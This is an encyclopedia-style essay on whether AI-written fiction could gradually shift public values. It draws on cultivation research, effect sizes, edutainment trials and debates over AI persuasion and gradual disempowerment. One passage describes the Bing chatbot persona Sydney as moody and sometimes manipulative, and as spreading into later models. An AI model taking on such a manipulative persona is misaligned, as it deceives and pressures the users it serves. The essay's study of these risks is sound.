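# AI-generated entertainment and slow changes in public values

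## Values, attitudes and how influence on them is measured

AI-generated entertainment is fiction, animation and similar material that people make wholly or partly with generative AI. Researchers have studied for decades whether television and radio change what audiences believe and care about. They can now ask whether stories written with AI could shift a public's values over months and years. Values here are general and fairly stable priorities about what is good or right, such as obedience, equality or tradition. Developers already run persuasion evaluations, which test how far an AI system can change people's beliefs or behaviour, but these usually cover one session and could miss slow effects. Most of the evidence on slow effects comes from television and radio.

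Suppose a viewer watches the same kind of serial every evening for three years. The plots differ, but in most of them the obedient child does well and the child who talks back ends badly. An interviewer who questioned her after any one episode would find no change. After three years she might have changed, but it isn't obvious what the interviewer should ask about. She might rate obedience more highly, or she might only have come to believe that defiant children usually end badly or that her neighbours prize obedience. She might also have changed just as much over those three years without the serials.

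### What a survey can ask about

*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Obedience is a value in this sense because it can matter at work, at school, in politics and at home. How people rank their values matters as much as which values they hold, since many people like both tradition and novelty but differ over which should give way. To measure values, Schwartz has interviewers describe a person, for example with the sentence "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her", and then ask "How much like you is this person?" The six possible answers run from "very much like me" to "not like me at all".

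An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable judgement of one particular thing. *Attitudes*, a handbook chapter (Tormala and Rucker, 2025), gives the examples of backing a candidate, disliking a brand and loving one's home town. The question "Do you favour or oppose same-sex marriage?" measures an attitude. A belief about the world is a view of what is true, whether or not anyone likes it. In a Rwandan study of a radio serial, interviewers read out "Mass violence comes about suddenly" and recorded how strongly people agreed (Paluck, 2009, *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*).

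A perceived norm is what a person thinks others around them do or approve of. Paluck's interviewers asked about it using the statement "There is mistrust in my community". According to *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, people's perceptions of norms rarely match how those around them behave.

Perceived norms can change without a change in personal attitudes. Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) recounts that when the US Supreme Court ruled for same-sex marriage in 2015, Americans became more convinced that other Americans supported it, but their own attitudes did not change. Whether a pollster found an effect would therefore have depended on which of the two they asked about. Norms and attitudes are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. Paluck classifies a statement about whether respondents advise their own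 children to marry within their group as a norm item, though it seems to reflect a personal attitude at least as much. Answers to that item changed, while answers to the item about mistrust in the community, a purer measure of what others do, did not.

Values can be expected to change more slowly than beliefs or attitudes. A single fact can overturn a belief, and a scandal can turn people against a candidate, but neither gives people a direct reason to abandon a priority that applies in every situation. Schwartz also traces value priorities to temperament and to lasting social circumstances such as education and occupation, which an evening of viewing does not change.

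*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) uses data on 1,599 Dutch people followed from 2008 to 2020. The study compared each person's standing on a value, relative to everyone else, at the start and at the end. The correlation averaged 0.44, where 1 would mean that everybody had kept their place. It was only slightly higher, at 0.53, between neighbouring waves one to three years apart, so much of the apparent change over twelve years is probably noise from short questionnaires. Real change was greatest among the youngest. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023), which uses German data spanning 18 and 26 years, reports that values kept changing up to about age 40, though more slowly than in youth.

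The values of a whole population can change substantially. The World Values Survey, a long-running international study, shows people a list of qualities that children might learn at home and lets them pick up to five as especially important, according to IHSN's *Child qualities* (2021), a catalogue entry for the question. *Good manners, obedience and unselfishness*, from the Policy Institute at King's College London, reports that half of Britons picked obedience in 1998, but only 11% did in 2022. Young people replacing old ones cannot fully explain the drop, since the share within the pre-war generation fell from 56% to 24% between 1999 and 2022. Some of the drop may reflect the five-pick limit, because hard work and imagination became more popular over the same decades, but the figures don't show the cause.

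They do indicate the pace of change. A fall of 39 percentage points in 24 years averages about five points every three years, which is barely more than the sampling error in a comparison of two polls of a thousand people each. A researcher who followed this very large change for only three years, as long as the viewer watched her serials, could easily have missed it.

Researchers can mistake the effect of current events on survey answers for a change in values. Schwartz describes a popular four-item test that sorts people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists" by the goals they want their country to pursue. Replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changes how many people fall into each group, and which version yields more materialists depends on whether inflation or unemployment is high at the time.

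### Arguments, planted messages and patterns

The plainest form of influence is an argument made to someone, such as a chatbot's case for a carbon tax. The listener knows what the argument is about and can object, and a researcher knows which attitude to measure before and after it.

Storytellers can also plant a message in a story. Paluck studied one such serial, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), which the organisation LaBenevolencija produced for Rwandan radio ten years after the 1994 genocide. It follows two fictional communities through a land shortage, official favouritism, an attack and its aftermath. The scriptwriters listed lessons they wanted listeners to learn, such as that violence builds gradually and that traumatised people can recover, and had characters such as a wise man and a healer voice them. This kind of entertainment is called edutainment. Listeners may not notice its purpose,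 but the makers can state it, so a researcher again knows what to test.

The obedient children in the opening example belong to neither group. Each writer found a satisfying ending, and the endings happen to reward obedience, though nobody decided that they should. An editor who checked the scripts one by one would find nothing wrong, because the pattern exists only across the whole run. When such patterns gradually shape beliefs and values, media researchers call it cultivation.

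Patterns across stories are much harder to study than planted messages. Researchers have to count outcomes over a large body of stories before they have a hypothesis to test, and they seldom have a pattern-free version of the culture to show a comparison group. Results about arguments or edutainment also carry over to patterns only loosely, because a planted message has a team working to make it effective, while an unplanned pattern is repeated thousands of times and gives the audience little cause to resist. Which of these matters more is an empirical question. AI makes it pressing because one model can write stories for a great many people, and any pattern in its plots would recur on a scale that no single human writer reaches.

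### The size of a shift

The percentage-point shift is the easiest measure to read: 50% falling to 11% is a shift of 39 points. It works for yes-or-no answers. For scales, psychologists mostly use two others. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. Pearson's r is the correlation between two quantities, such as hours of viewing and the importance a person gives to obedience. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. When two groups are of equal size, one measure converts into the other:

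d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

A correlation of r = 0.1 converts to d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.2 / √0.99, which is almost exactly 0.2. Squaring r gives the share of variance explained, here 1%.

People have often used the squared correlation, or share of variance explained, to settle arguments that it should not have settled. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) shows how it can mislead, using a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever lands heads. The nickel's correlation with the winnings is 0.45 and the dime's is 0.89, a ratio of two to one that matches the coins' values. Squaring the correlations gives 20% and 80%, which wrongly suggests that the dime matters four times as much. Funder and Ozer prefer to compare effects with familiar ones. For example, the correlation between taking antihistamines and relief from a runny nose is 0.11,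 and the correlation between taking drugs like ibuprofen and pain relief is 0.14. The average published effect in social psychology is about 0.21, which is probably an overestimate because journals favour striking results. A correlation of 0.1 for entertainment would therefore be modest but not negligible.

The usual conversion between d and r assumes two groups of equal size, which can mislead media researchers because heavy viewers of any one genre are seldom half the population. McGrath and Meyer warn in *When Effect Sizes Disagree* that r depends on the relative sizes of the groups, while d does not. If only one person in twenty watches heavily, a d of 0.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.04. That is less than half the r for equal groups, even though heavy viewers differ from everyone else by the same amount in both cases.

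A small change in an average can matter more at the edges of a population than in the middle. Suppose scores on some value follow a bell curve, and people above a certain cut-off act on that value, say by voting for a party that promises stricter schools. If the whole curve moves up, the share above the cut-off grows as follows.

| r | d | Variance explained | A 50% share becomes | A 10% share becomes | A 2.3% share becomes |
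|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25% | 54% | 12% | 2.9% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 1% | 58% | 14% | 3.6% |
| 0.20 | 0.41 | 4% | 66% | 19% | 5.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 9% | 74% | 26% | 8.5% |

A shift of d = 0.2 adds eight points to the majority and enlarges the group at the far edge by more than half. In Paluck's study, the serial moved answers to the marriage item by 0.25 to 0.28 on a scale that works much like d. She equates this to a drop from 50% to roughly 40% in the likelihood of advising marriage within the group. If the likelihood started at 10%, the same effect would lower it by only about four points.

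Environmental health researchers use this reasoning. *Synthetic Food Colors and Neurobehavioral Hazards* applies it to intelligence scores, where 2.3% of people start below 70, to argue that an effect of 0.18 is not trivial. *Consequential (and inconsequential) environmental epidemiology* is more sceptical. It requires that the small change be causal and that there be independent evidence that the supposed consequences follow. The second condition is hard to meet for values, because nobody has a cut-off for obedience as schools have for test scores. The table also assumes that everyone moves by the same amount. If a tenth of viewers moved by two standard deviations and the rest did not move, the average shift would still be 0.2, but the 2.3% share would rise to about 7%.

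### Telling cause from coincidence

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the exposure by chance. Paluck matched twelve Rwandan communities in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to *Musekeweya* and the other to a serial about health. For a year, research assistants played each month's four episodes to groups of about 40 adults. Since the groups differed only by chance at the outset, a difference at the end comes from either the programme or luck, and researchers can calculate how likely luck alone would be to produce a difference that large.

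Experiments support causal claims more directly than any other design, but they are limited in duration and realism. Paluck criticises laboratory experiments for measuring the short-term effects of simplified and often fictitious material. When she looked for field experiments on media and prejudice, she found ten, all of which used television programmes in North American classrooms. Researchers cannot assign people to watch ten years of television, or keep a comparison group from watching it.

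Surveys cover those ten years cheaply by asking thousands of people how much they watch and what they think, then checking whether the answers are correlated. But the viewer in the opening example may have chosen her serials because she already valued obedience, or her age may explain both her viewing and her values. Statistical adjustment removes only the alternative causes that researchers measured. Interviewing the same people repeatedly is better because it shows which change came first and, as Leijen and colleagues stress, separates the effect of growing older from that of belonging to a generation, though a hidden third cause can still explain both changes.

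A natural experiment uses a real event that exposes some people and not others almost as if by chance. For example, a hill may block a television signal from one valley but not from the next. Researchers can then follow whole communities through years of ordinary viewing, which no trial allows. The comparison is less reliable the further exposure is from random. If broadcasters reach richer towns first, wealth may account for the difference. A television signal also brings news, advertising and evenings indoors as well as serials, so researchers cannot tell from a change in values alone which of these caused it.

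The same-sex marriage ruling allows only a weaker version of this design, because it reached every American at once and left no unexposed group. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) therefore combined a five-wave survey of 1,063 people with a separate experiment. Before the decision, they told some participants in the experiment that experts expected a ruling in favor of same-sex marriage, and told others that experts expected a ruling against it. Perceived norms shifted in both the survey and the experiment, but personal attitudes shifted only in the experiment.

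## Three views on whether the danger is real

Media researchers and AI developers disagree about whether to worry about slow influence through AI entertainment. Some think it is a neglected danger. Others think entertainment has too little power over its audience for AI to make much difference. A third group expects most of the harm to come from chatbots that argue with their users. Few of them have written specifically about AI fiction and values. The sceptics mostly discuss elections and the developers mostly discuss chatbots, so applying their arguments to entertainment takes some guesswork.

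### A neglected channel

The worry rests on four premises:

1. Entertainment shifts the values of people who watch or read a lot of it.
2. Small shifts last, or add up over the years.
3. AI changes how much entertainment people consume, or which values it favours.
4. The tests that developers run on AI systems cannot detect such a shift.

If all four premises are true, AI entertainment could change a public's values a lot before anybody noticed. The argument fails if any one of them is false, which makes it weaker than it sounds. Someone who gives each premise an independent 70% chance of being true should give all four together about a 24% chance (0.7⁴). That may still be enough to justify some inexpensive checks, since people whose values have changed may see no reason to change them back.

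The first premise comes mostly from George Gerbner, an American communication researcher who began the study of cultivation in the 1960s. Gerbner thought researchers were wrong to focus on the effects of single programmes, because any one message matters much less than what a culture's television stories have in common. People grow up with these stories, which repeatedly show them who has power, who gets hurt and what kinds of behaviour are rewarded. He therefore wanted researchers to start with message system analysis, which means systematically counting who and what appears in a large body of content and what happens to them, and only then to compare heavy viewers with light ones. If Gerbner was right, an experiment that shows one episode to half its participants will find almost nothing, because both halves have already watched years of similar episodes.

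Gerbner studied stories that people wrote. The fullest argument that culture made by AI is different comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), which describes how humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, without any AI system seizing power. The paper treats ideas, customs and values as variants that compete to spread, a little like organisms. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as a good recipe does, and others because they exploit a human weakness. Both kinds have always needed people to carry them on, which has limited the damage, because a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. The printing press and the video camera changed how culture spread, but a person still had to write the book or shoot the film. Once AI systems write stories, select them and pass them on, a variant can succeed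 because AI systems reproduce it easily, whatever its effect on people.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their exchanges with it, journalists wrote about it, and that text became part of the training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting now bring out a similar character in models from other companies. This shows that a pattern in machine-written text can spread without anyone intending it. Developers did react, and they now usually modify their public models to keep Sydney from reappearing. But a tendency to write stories in which obedient children prosper would not be strange enough to make the news, as Sydney was.

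Kulveit and colleagues also expect culture to change faster. Companies already show different versions of the same content to different users and keep whichever holds attention best, and AI would let them try vastly more versions. Societies have slowly developed what *Gradual Disempowerment* calls cultural "antibodies" to spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction, and faster change would leave less time to develop them. Even in the paper's milder future, people lose control over culture while human art flourishes. The paper compares this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

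The paper's argument is theoretical, and it includes no measurements of anyone's values. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, says they all assume that AI progress will continue without interruption. The part about entertainment depends less on this assumption than the rest, since AI systems can already write stories cheaply and to order.

Cheap, made-to-order stories could change entertainment in two quite different ways. *Entertainment v culture*, an essay in Monash Lens, illustrates the first with a hypothetical streaming service that lets a viewer choose the genre, some plot devices and the stars, living or dead, and generates the film in about five minutes. High production costs currently push studios towards films that please millions. Without those costs, a service could make a separate film for every customer. The essay warns that people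 who only ever get what they like will lose the ability to seek out anything else. *When a Dialog becomes a Monologue* (Jerrentrup and Villalba, 2025) adds that custom fiction could weaken the shared stories that help hold democracies together.

If the films differ in substance, Gerbner's worry partly stops applying, because a public that watches a billion different films no longer has a common system of stories. But the films may differ only on the surface. The viewer picks a spy thriller and a star and leaves everything else to the model, including whether the agent who disobeys orders gets the happy ending. A model's default lean is the pattern of values its stories show when nobody has asked for one. If one model with a strong default lean wrote a large share of those billion films, the audience would again have a common system of stories without knowing it. Fragmentation and uniformity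 are different predictions, and evidence for one counts somewhat against the other, though people who worry about AI entertainment often mention them together.

Of the work on testing, *AI as Entertainment* (Kommers and Holtzman, 2026) comes closest to this worry. Kommers and Holtzman call the field of AI "unprepared to measure or respond to" the effects of entertaining AI content on society. Part of their case is that AI companies have to earn back enormous investments, and if sales of workplace tools fall short, film, music, games and short video are markets big enough to make up the difference. They expect the need for revenue to shape the technology more than any other consideration, so they think researchers should know what good AI entertainment would look like before the companies decide for themselves.

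Kommers and Holtzman took a survey of AI evaluations by Burden and colleagues and sorted the tests by whether they concern intelligence or culture, and whether they look for benefits or harms. Tests of intelligence cover both benefits and harms. Exam questions and scientific tasks measure what a capable system could contribute, and tests for strategic deception measure what it could do wrong. Tests of culture look almost only for harms, such as social bias, content that breaks a platform's rules, or answers that violate common moral standards. Kommers and Holtzman offer this as a rough sketch and acknowledge that there are counterexamples. They compare the situation with that of social media companies, which optimised for engagement largely because they could count it.

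Their alternative is "thick entertainment", a name they adapt from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who held that nobody can understand a symbol or ritual without its social context. They want evaluators to ask what a story contributes to people's sense of meaning, identity and connection. Their suggestions include comparing what people think of something while watching it with what they think of it afterward, and measuring whether a story leaves room for interpretation. Their model is *Adolescence*, a 2025 television series about a 13-year-old accused of murder, which was hard to watch and hugely popular.

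*AI as Entertainment* supports the fourth premise less directly than its opening suggests. Kommers and Holtzman think that clear and rigorous standards for cultural harms already exist, but that an account of benefits is missing. They don't claim that anyone has shown a slow drift in values. The harm tests they list all examine what a system produces, so an evaluator could run every one without asking viewers anything. A model could pass them all and still write ten thousand inoffensive stories in which obedience is rewarded. This gap could still support the premise, though on narrower grounds than theirs. Neither they nor Kulveit and colleagues say much about whether small shifts in an audience last, and the worry is weak unless they do.

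### Weak effects

The sceptical view is older than most television. Joseph Klapper, an American researcher who reviewed the early decades of media research, reported as its main finding that mass communication is "rarely, if ever, the prime mover" and tends to reinforce what its audience already leaned towards (Klapper, 1963). People choose what to watch, and notice and remember the parts that suit them. On this view, the fans of serials about obedient children are mostly people who already thought children should obey.

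Reinforcement is also influence. If a value is declining everywhere, as obedience was in Britain, then serials that preserved it among their viewers would have made a difference, even though those viewers would not have changed. An interviewer who saw only those viewers, before and after, would report no effect. Klapper seems to have understood this better than some of the people who cite him. According to Papacharissi's *Uses and Gratifications*, Klapper concluded in his 1960 book that media effects were minor and less powerful than the public believed, but he pointed researchers towards indirect and long-term effects that depend on a mix of psychological and social factors. He also complained that his colleagues kept using models with one cause and one effect after they knew these were inadequate. A slow change in values through entertainment is close to the kind of effect he left open.

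Stuart Hall, the British cultural theorist, gave a different reason for doubt. *Encoding/Decoding* (Hall, 1980) describes television as a process in which producers put a meaning into a programme and audiences have to decode it before it can have any effect. Viewers whose lives differ from the producers' may decode it differently. Cultural Studies Now (2025) summarises the three positions Hall thought a viewer could take. She can accept the intended meaning in full, accept it in part and adapt it to her own experience, or reject it and interpret the programme in an opposing way. After watching the serials in which the defiant child ends badly, one viewer might conclude that children should obey. Another might agree in general but make an exception for her own daughter, who has good reasons for being difficult. A third might think the child was brave and the village cruel.

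This is a serious problem for anyone who tries to infer what audiences will come to believe by counting the endings in a thousand stories. But it gives no reason to expect that effects will be small, and Hall's other views count against that conclusion. He thought that every society has "preferred readings", which have its institutions and distribution of power built into them. He also thought that some codes are so widespread, and learned so early, that people no longer notice them as codes. The maker and the viewer agree so completely that the meaning seems natural. If Hall is right, viewers resist most when they think someone is sending them a message, and an unplanned pattern like the one in the obedience serials would rarely give that impression.

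The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, the best-known recent defender of the audience, argues that people are much less gullible than they think others are. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) draws on his work to argue that mass persuasion mostly fails when it goes against people's incentives, preferences or values. *Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) had already applied this view to AI. It argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, partly because, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, most people pay little attention to targeted messages.

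The argument also has an evolutionary version. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post that on balance takes persuasive AI seriously, grants that there should be no easy way for an untrusted party to manipulate a human being, presumably because ancestors who were easy to manipulate would have fared worse. Much depends on the party being untrusted. People check a stranger's claims because a false one could harm them. A serial makes no claims that a viewer would think to check, and its characters are familiar to her after three years of watching them every evening. Whether this lowers her guard depends on how stories work, which the general argument about gullibility doesn't address.

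Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic Yet* is about elections, but its central point also applies to entertainment. To change anything, AI content has to be produced, reach people and persuade them. AI makes production cheap, but people's limited attention constrains the other two steps, and that attention does not grow with the amount of content. Extra supply matters only where there was unmet demand, and the internet was full of bad information long before chatbots, most of it unread. Fiction seems to be in the same position. Jerrentrup and Villalba cite an estimate that publishers brought out 220,000 works of fiction in 2022, which is already several lifetimes of reading.

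This is a strong reply to people who fear a flood of AI stories, but it doesn't address the fear that AI will change what the stories are like. Suppose a viewer watches two hours of serials a night, all written by people. Five years later she still watches two hours a night, but a model writes half of the serials. She now spends an hour a night with that model's default lean. Simon and Altay also list entertainment among the things that compete with political messages for attention. Entertainment usually wins that competition, so scarce attention is a better reason to dismiss AI propaganda than to dismiss AI entertainment.

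Simon and Altay anticipate the objection that repeated exposure over a long time might persuade people even if single messages don't. Experiments have found that people are more likely to believe a claim they have heard before. But when researchers repeated false statements by Donald Trump, belief rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats, and the effect of repetition disappears when people distrust the source. Simon and Altay's main evidence is a field experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues on 1,711,547 American voters who seemed open to persuasion and who received an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, about three a day. The campaign had detectable but small effects on turnout, far below what commentators tend to assume. A separate analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people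 chose in general elections.

These results are evidence against the view that small influences simply add up. If each of the 754 advertisements had moved a voter even slightly, and the effects had lasted, the total should have been easy to detect. The comparison with entertainment is imperfect, mainly because everybody knows what a political advertisement is for and because the other side runs advertisements too. Eight months is also a short time for values to change, and an election campaign would not be expected to alter how much people care about tradition or equality. The experiment shows that heavy repetition can fail under conditions that favour resistance, but nobody has run an equivalent experiment with serials.

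### Conversation first

One can accept that AI can change minds and still think that entertainment is the wrong place to look for the danger, because a chatbot can respond to each user's particular concerns. If a user says she opposes a carbon tax because of heating costs, the chatbot can address those costs, whereas a serial has to present the same material to everyone or, at best, rely on guesses about each viewer.

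Even sceptics about mass persuasion now concede that chatbots can change people's minds. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts that chatbots have reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and their worries about the HPV vaccine. He cites a large study by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, which found that chatbots persuade mostly by packing a lot of information into their arguments. Tailoring the message to the individual helped only a little. Some of the most persuasive models were also among the least accurate. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science* on two big studies of this kind, Argyle reads them as evidence of an extensive threat of misinformation.

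The advantage of conversation is largest for a single exposure. But people in these experiments were paid to talk to a chatbot, and Simon doubts they would do so at home. Simon and Altay add that chatbots are not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, and that reaching large numbers of people with them still costs more than ordinary campaigning. By contrast, people pay for entertainment themselves and come back every night. As a made-up example, suppose one conversation moves an attitude by 0.2 standard deviations and one episode moves it by 0.002. A nightly viewer's attitude would move as far after a hundred episodes if every small effect lasted, but never would if each one faded within a week. So the case for worrying about conversation first depends partly on whether small effects add up, which its defenders seldom discuss.

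They have a better argument from testing. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study of AI manipulation in which researchers measure each participant's attitude, then randomly assign participants to explicit steering by AI, non-explicit steering by AI, or a comparison group without AI. They then measure the attitude again and check whether behaviour has changed too. A developer can run such a study before releasing a model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for handling severe risks from its most advanced models, provides for assessing dangerous capabilities before a new model's first external deployment, except for some low-risk releases. No company could run a three-year trial of a model's stories on that schedule, because the model would be obsolete before the results came in. People with limited money for testing might sensibly begin with the danger they know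 how to measure.

Conversation is more dangerous than stories because anyone who can measure its persuasive effect in an afternoon can also train a model to persuade better. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes persuasion as profitable and easy to train for. A producer who wanted to use serials to make a country more obedient would have to wait years to learn whether the plan was working. But producers quickly learn what keeps people watching, so stories could still drift towards whatever holds attention, and any change in values would be a side effect.

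The last argument is that slow harms give a society time to respond. Google uses it in its framework when deciding how carefully developers should guard a model's weights, the learned numbers someone would have to steal to run the model without safeguards. For a model capable of dangerous manipulation, Google recommends "Security level 2+", which includes extra protection against insiders and well-resourced outside groups. For a model that could fully automate the work of a team of AI researchers, it recommends level 4. Google doesn't recommend more security for the manipulation case because of the "lower velocity of harm scenarios" and the "viability of social defenses" against large-scale misuse. If someone stole such a model and used it on the public, journalists, regulators and ordinary people would presumably have time to notice.

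That is a reasonable basis for deciding how much to spend on protection against thieves, and Google uses it only for that. The company doesn't say that slow harms need no testing, and it calls research on harmful manipulation "nascent". Its threshold also concerns what happens when people interact with a model, so a finished film probably wouldn't count.

The argument supports putting entertainment second in general only if two further assumptions hold. The first is that defences develop at least as fast as the threat, which Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make harder. The second is that somebody notices the change while it is still small. Even Britain's turn away from obedience would have been easy to miss over a few years, and extra time is of little use if nobody is measuring the change. This second assumption seems to be the weakest point in the case for putting conversation first,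 although a regular survey would partly address it.

Conversation and entertainment are also becoming harder to tell apart. Kommers and Holtzman cite a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 73% had used AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or a fictional character. Just over half used them regularly, and the most common reason was entertainment. A teenager who spends a year in a running story with one of these characters gets both the responsiveness of a chatbot and the repetition of a serial. Single-session tests can't measure the effects of a year of use, and research on television didn't cover characters who reply. If both groups of worriers are partly right, the effects should be largest in long-running stories like these.

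### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about priorities, and funding both kinds of research could settle it. The rest is about questions of fact and one question of judgement.

1. What does long exposure to entertainment do to people? Gerbner's followers expect heavy viewers to absorb the patterns in what they watch. Klapper's expect them to have chosen programmes that match what they already thought. Studies of places where television arrived at different times can help to separate the two, and trials of edutainment show what stories can do when somebody designs them to change minds.
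2. Do small effects add up or fade? The worry about entertainment needs them to last. The 754 advertisements suggest that they often don't, at least in politics.
3. What does AI change? If it only adds to an existing surplus of stories, scarce attention protects the audience. If it replaces human writers and its stories share a default lean, people could watch exactly as much as before and still be exposed to something new.
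4. What do current tests measure? Those who put conversation first can point to experiments that detect persuasion within a session. Those who worry about entertainment have to show that a shift over years could get past them.
5. Can anyone measure influence over years at all? If not, the worried can't prove their case, and the promise that society will notice slow harms in time is worth little.
6. When would a change in values be wrong? Two people could agree that AI serials had made a country less obedient and disagree about whether to be sorry. Kommers and Holtzman's complaint that nobody has defined good AI entertainment applies here too, because without some such standard a survey can report that values have moved but not whether anyone has been harmed.

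## Heavy viewing and beliefs about the world: fifty years of cultivation research

Gerbner's group at the University of Pennsylvania began studying in 1967 how years of watching television affect people. The project, called Cultural Indicators, started as a study for a US government commission on violence. According to Callanan and Rosenberger's *Cultivation Theory*, Gerbner wanted to know whether the patterns that recur on television shaped viewers' picture of society, and was not much concerned with whether they copied the violence they saw. One branch of the project studied the institutions that make television, but the project's best-known results came from counting what was on the screen and then questioning viewers.

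### From counting characters to questioning viewers

*Violence Profile No. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) describes the method as it stood after thirteen seasons. Each autumn the researchers videotaped a week of network drama, including children's programmes on weekend mornings. Coders trained for about four weeks, then worked in pairs to record every violent act and what happened to every major character. They counted only physical force that hurt or killed someone or credibly threatened to. They included slapstick and accidents, because a scriptwriter had decided who would get hurt.

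Two pairs of coders coded each programme independently, and the group scored their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between 1969 and 1976 the score was 0.93 for a character's sex, but only 0.69 for whether the character was "good" or "bad". Counting the values in a set of stories mostly involves judgements like the one about goodness.

The group combined its counts into a yearly Violence Index:

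Violence Index = %P + 2(R/P) + 2(R/H) + %V + %K

Here %P is the share of programmes with any violence, R/P and R/H are the violent acts per programme and per hour, %V is the share of major characters involved in violence, and %K is the share involved in killing. In 1979 the first four terms came to 81.0 + 10.0 + 16.2 + 62.7, and killing added about four points, for a total of 174, compared with a thirteen-year average of 178. The rankings of networks and time slots changed, but the overall level of violence and the pattern of who got hurt stayed much the same. In evening drama, six older women suffered violence for every one who committed it, while older men were slightly more likely to hurt others than to be hurt.

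For the survey, the group looked for facts on which television and life clearly differ. About 64% of major characters were involved in violence, whereas official figures for 1970 gave 0.32 violent crimes per 100 Americans. Interviewers then asked people for their own chances of being involved in violence in any given week, and offered "about one in ten" or "about one in a hundred". One in ten was the "television answer". The group compared heavy viewers, who watched more than four hours a day, with light viewers, who watched less than two:

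cultivation differential = % of heavy viewers giving the television answer − % of light viewers giving it

In a 1979 survey of more than 5,500 American adults, 84% of low-income respondents gave the television answer whether they were light or heavy viewers, so the differential in that group was zero. Among people with higher incomes, 62% of light viewers gave it, while heavy viewers were almost as pessimistic as the low-income group, so the differential was a little under 22 points.

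Even allowing for violence that never reaches the statistics, the lower answer, "one in a hundred," was probably much too high. Crime statistics count a year's crimes, so 0.32 per 100 people is about one in 16,000 per week. Even the highest estimate Gerbner and colleagues mention, 3.3 per 100, is only about one in 1,600. Heavy viewers chose the larger of two overestimates more often than light viewers, who weren't necessarily well informed themselves.

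### Mainstreaming and resonance

The income result is an example of what the researchers called mainstreaming, in which heavy viewers from different groups hold more similar views than light viewers from those groups. Another example comes from their "Mean World" index, which combined three questions about whether other people are fair, helpful and trustworthy. Non-white Americans were more mistrustful than white Americans on average. Heavier viewing went with more mistrust among white respondents and with less among non-white respondents (r = −0.10).

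Mainstreaming can change the public's views without changing the average view. If the obedience serials worked this way, strict parents who watched them would relax a little and lenient parents would become stricter. A survey that reported only the average would show no effect, so researchers have to check whether groups have moved closer together. They may not do this often enough. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Cumulative Exposure* quotes the center's research director, Daniel Romer, who thinks that after fifty years mainstreaming "remains to be fully appreciated by cultivation researchers".

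The income result could also be a ceiling effect. When 84% of light viewers already give the television answer, heavy viewers don't have much room to exceed them. Gerbner and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but prefer their own account. A ceiling effect can't explain the mistrust result, though, because that association changed direction.

Resonance means that effects are stronger where a viewer's life matches what is on the screen. The group had no crime figures for respondents' neighbourhoods, so it assumed that city dwellers with low incomes probably lived with more crime. Among them, the correlation between viewing and an index of five beliefs about violence was 0.26, falling to 0.13 after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. Among city dwellers with high incomes, the adjusted correlation was zero. Results by age were similar. Elderly people were not the most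 likely victims of violent crime, but when interviewers asked whether they were, the cultivation differential was 13 points among people over 55 and −3 among people under 30.

But the same survey contains a result that fits resonance badly. Among people with high incomes outside the cities, presumably some of the safest in the sample, the adjusted correlation was 0.12, almost the same as for poor city dwellers. Mainstreaming could explain this, since these people would otherwise have had little fear. But the theory may be too easy to support if a stronger association counts as resonance among people who already live with danger and as mainstreaming among everyone else. The group even wrote that positive or negative correlations "can be taken as evidence of cultivation".

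### Hirsch's attack and the problem of cause

Paul Hirsch, an American sociologist, reanalysed the national surveys behind many of the group's claims. When he adjusted for several characteristics at once, most of the associations with viewing disappeared. He also divided viewers into finer groups and found that people who watched no television were more fearful and alienated than light viewers, while people who watched eight hours or more a day were less so than ordinary heavy viewers. If television makes people fearful, fear should rise with hours of viewing, but it did not at either end of the scale.

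Gerbner's group replied that non-viewers and extreme viewers were small and unusual groups. It also argued that the lack of an association across the whole sample could hide real ones within subgroups. Another sociologist, Michael Hughes, had likewise found that the overall link between viewing and alienation disappeared when several other variables were controlled for at once. Gerbner and colleagues accepted his result but showed that the adjusted correlation was still 0.14 among people who had been to college, and about zero among those who had not finished high school. Hirsch remained unconvinced in his rejoinder, *Distinguishing Good Speculation from Bad Theory* (1981).

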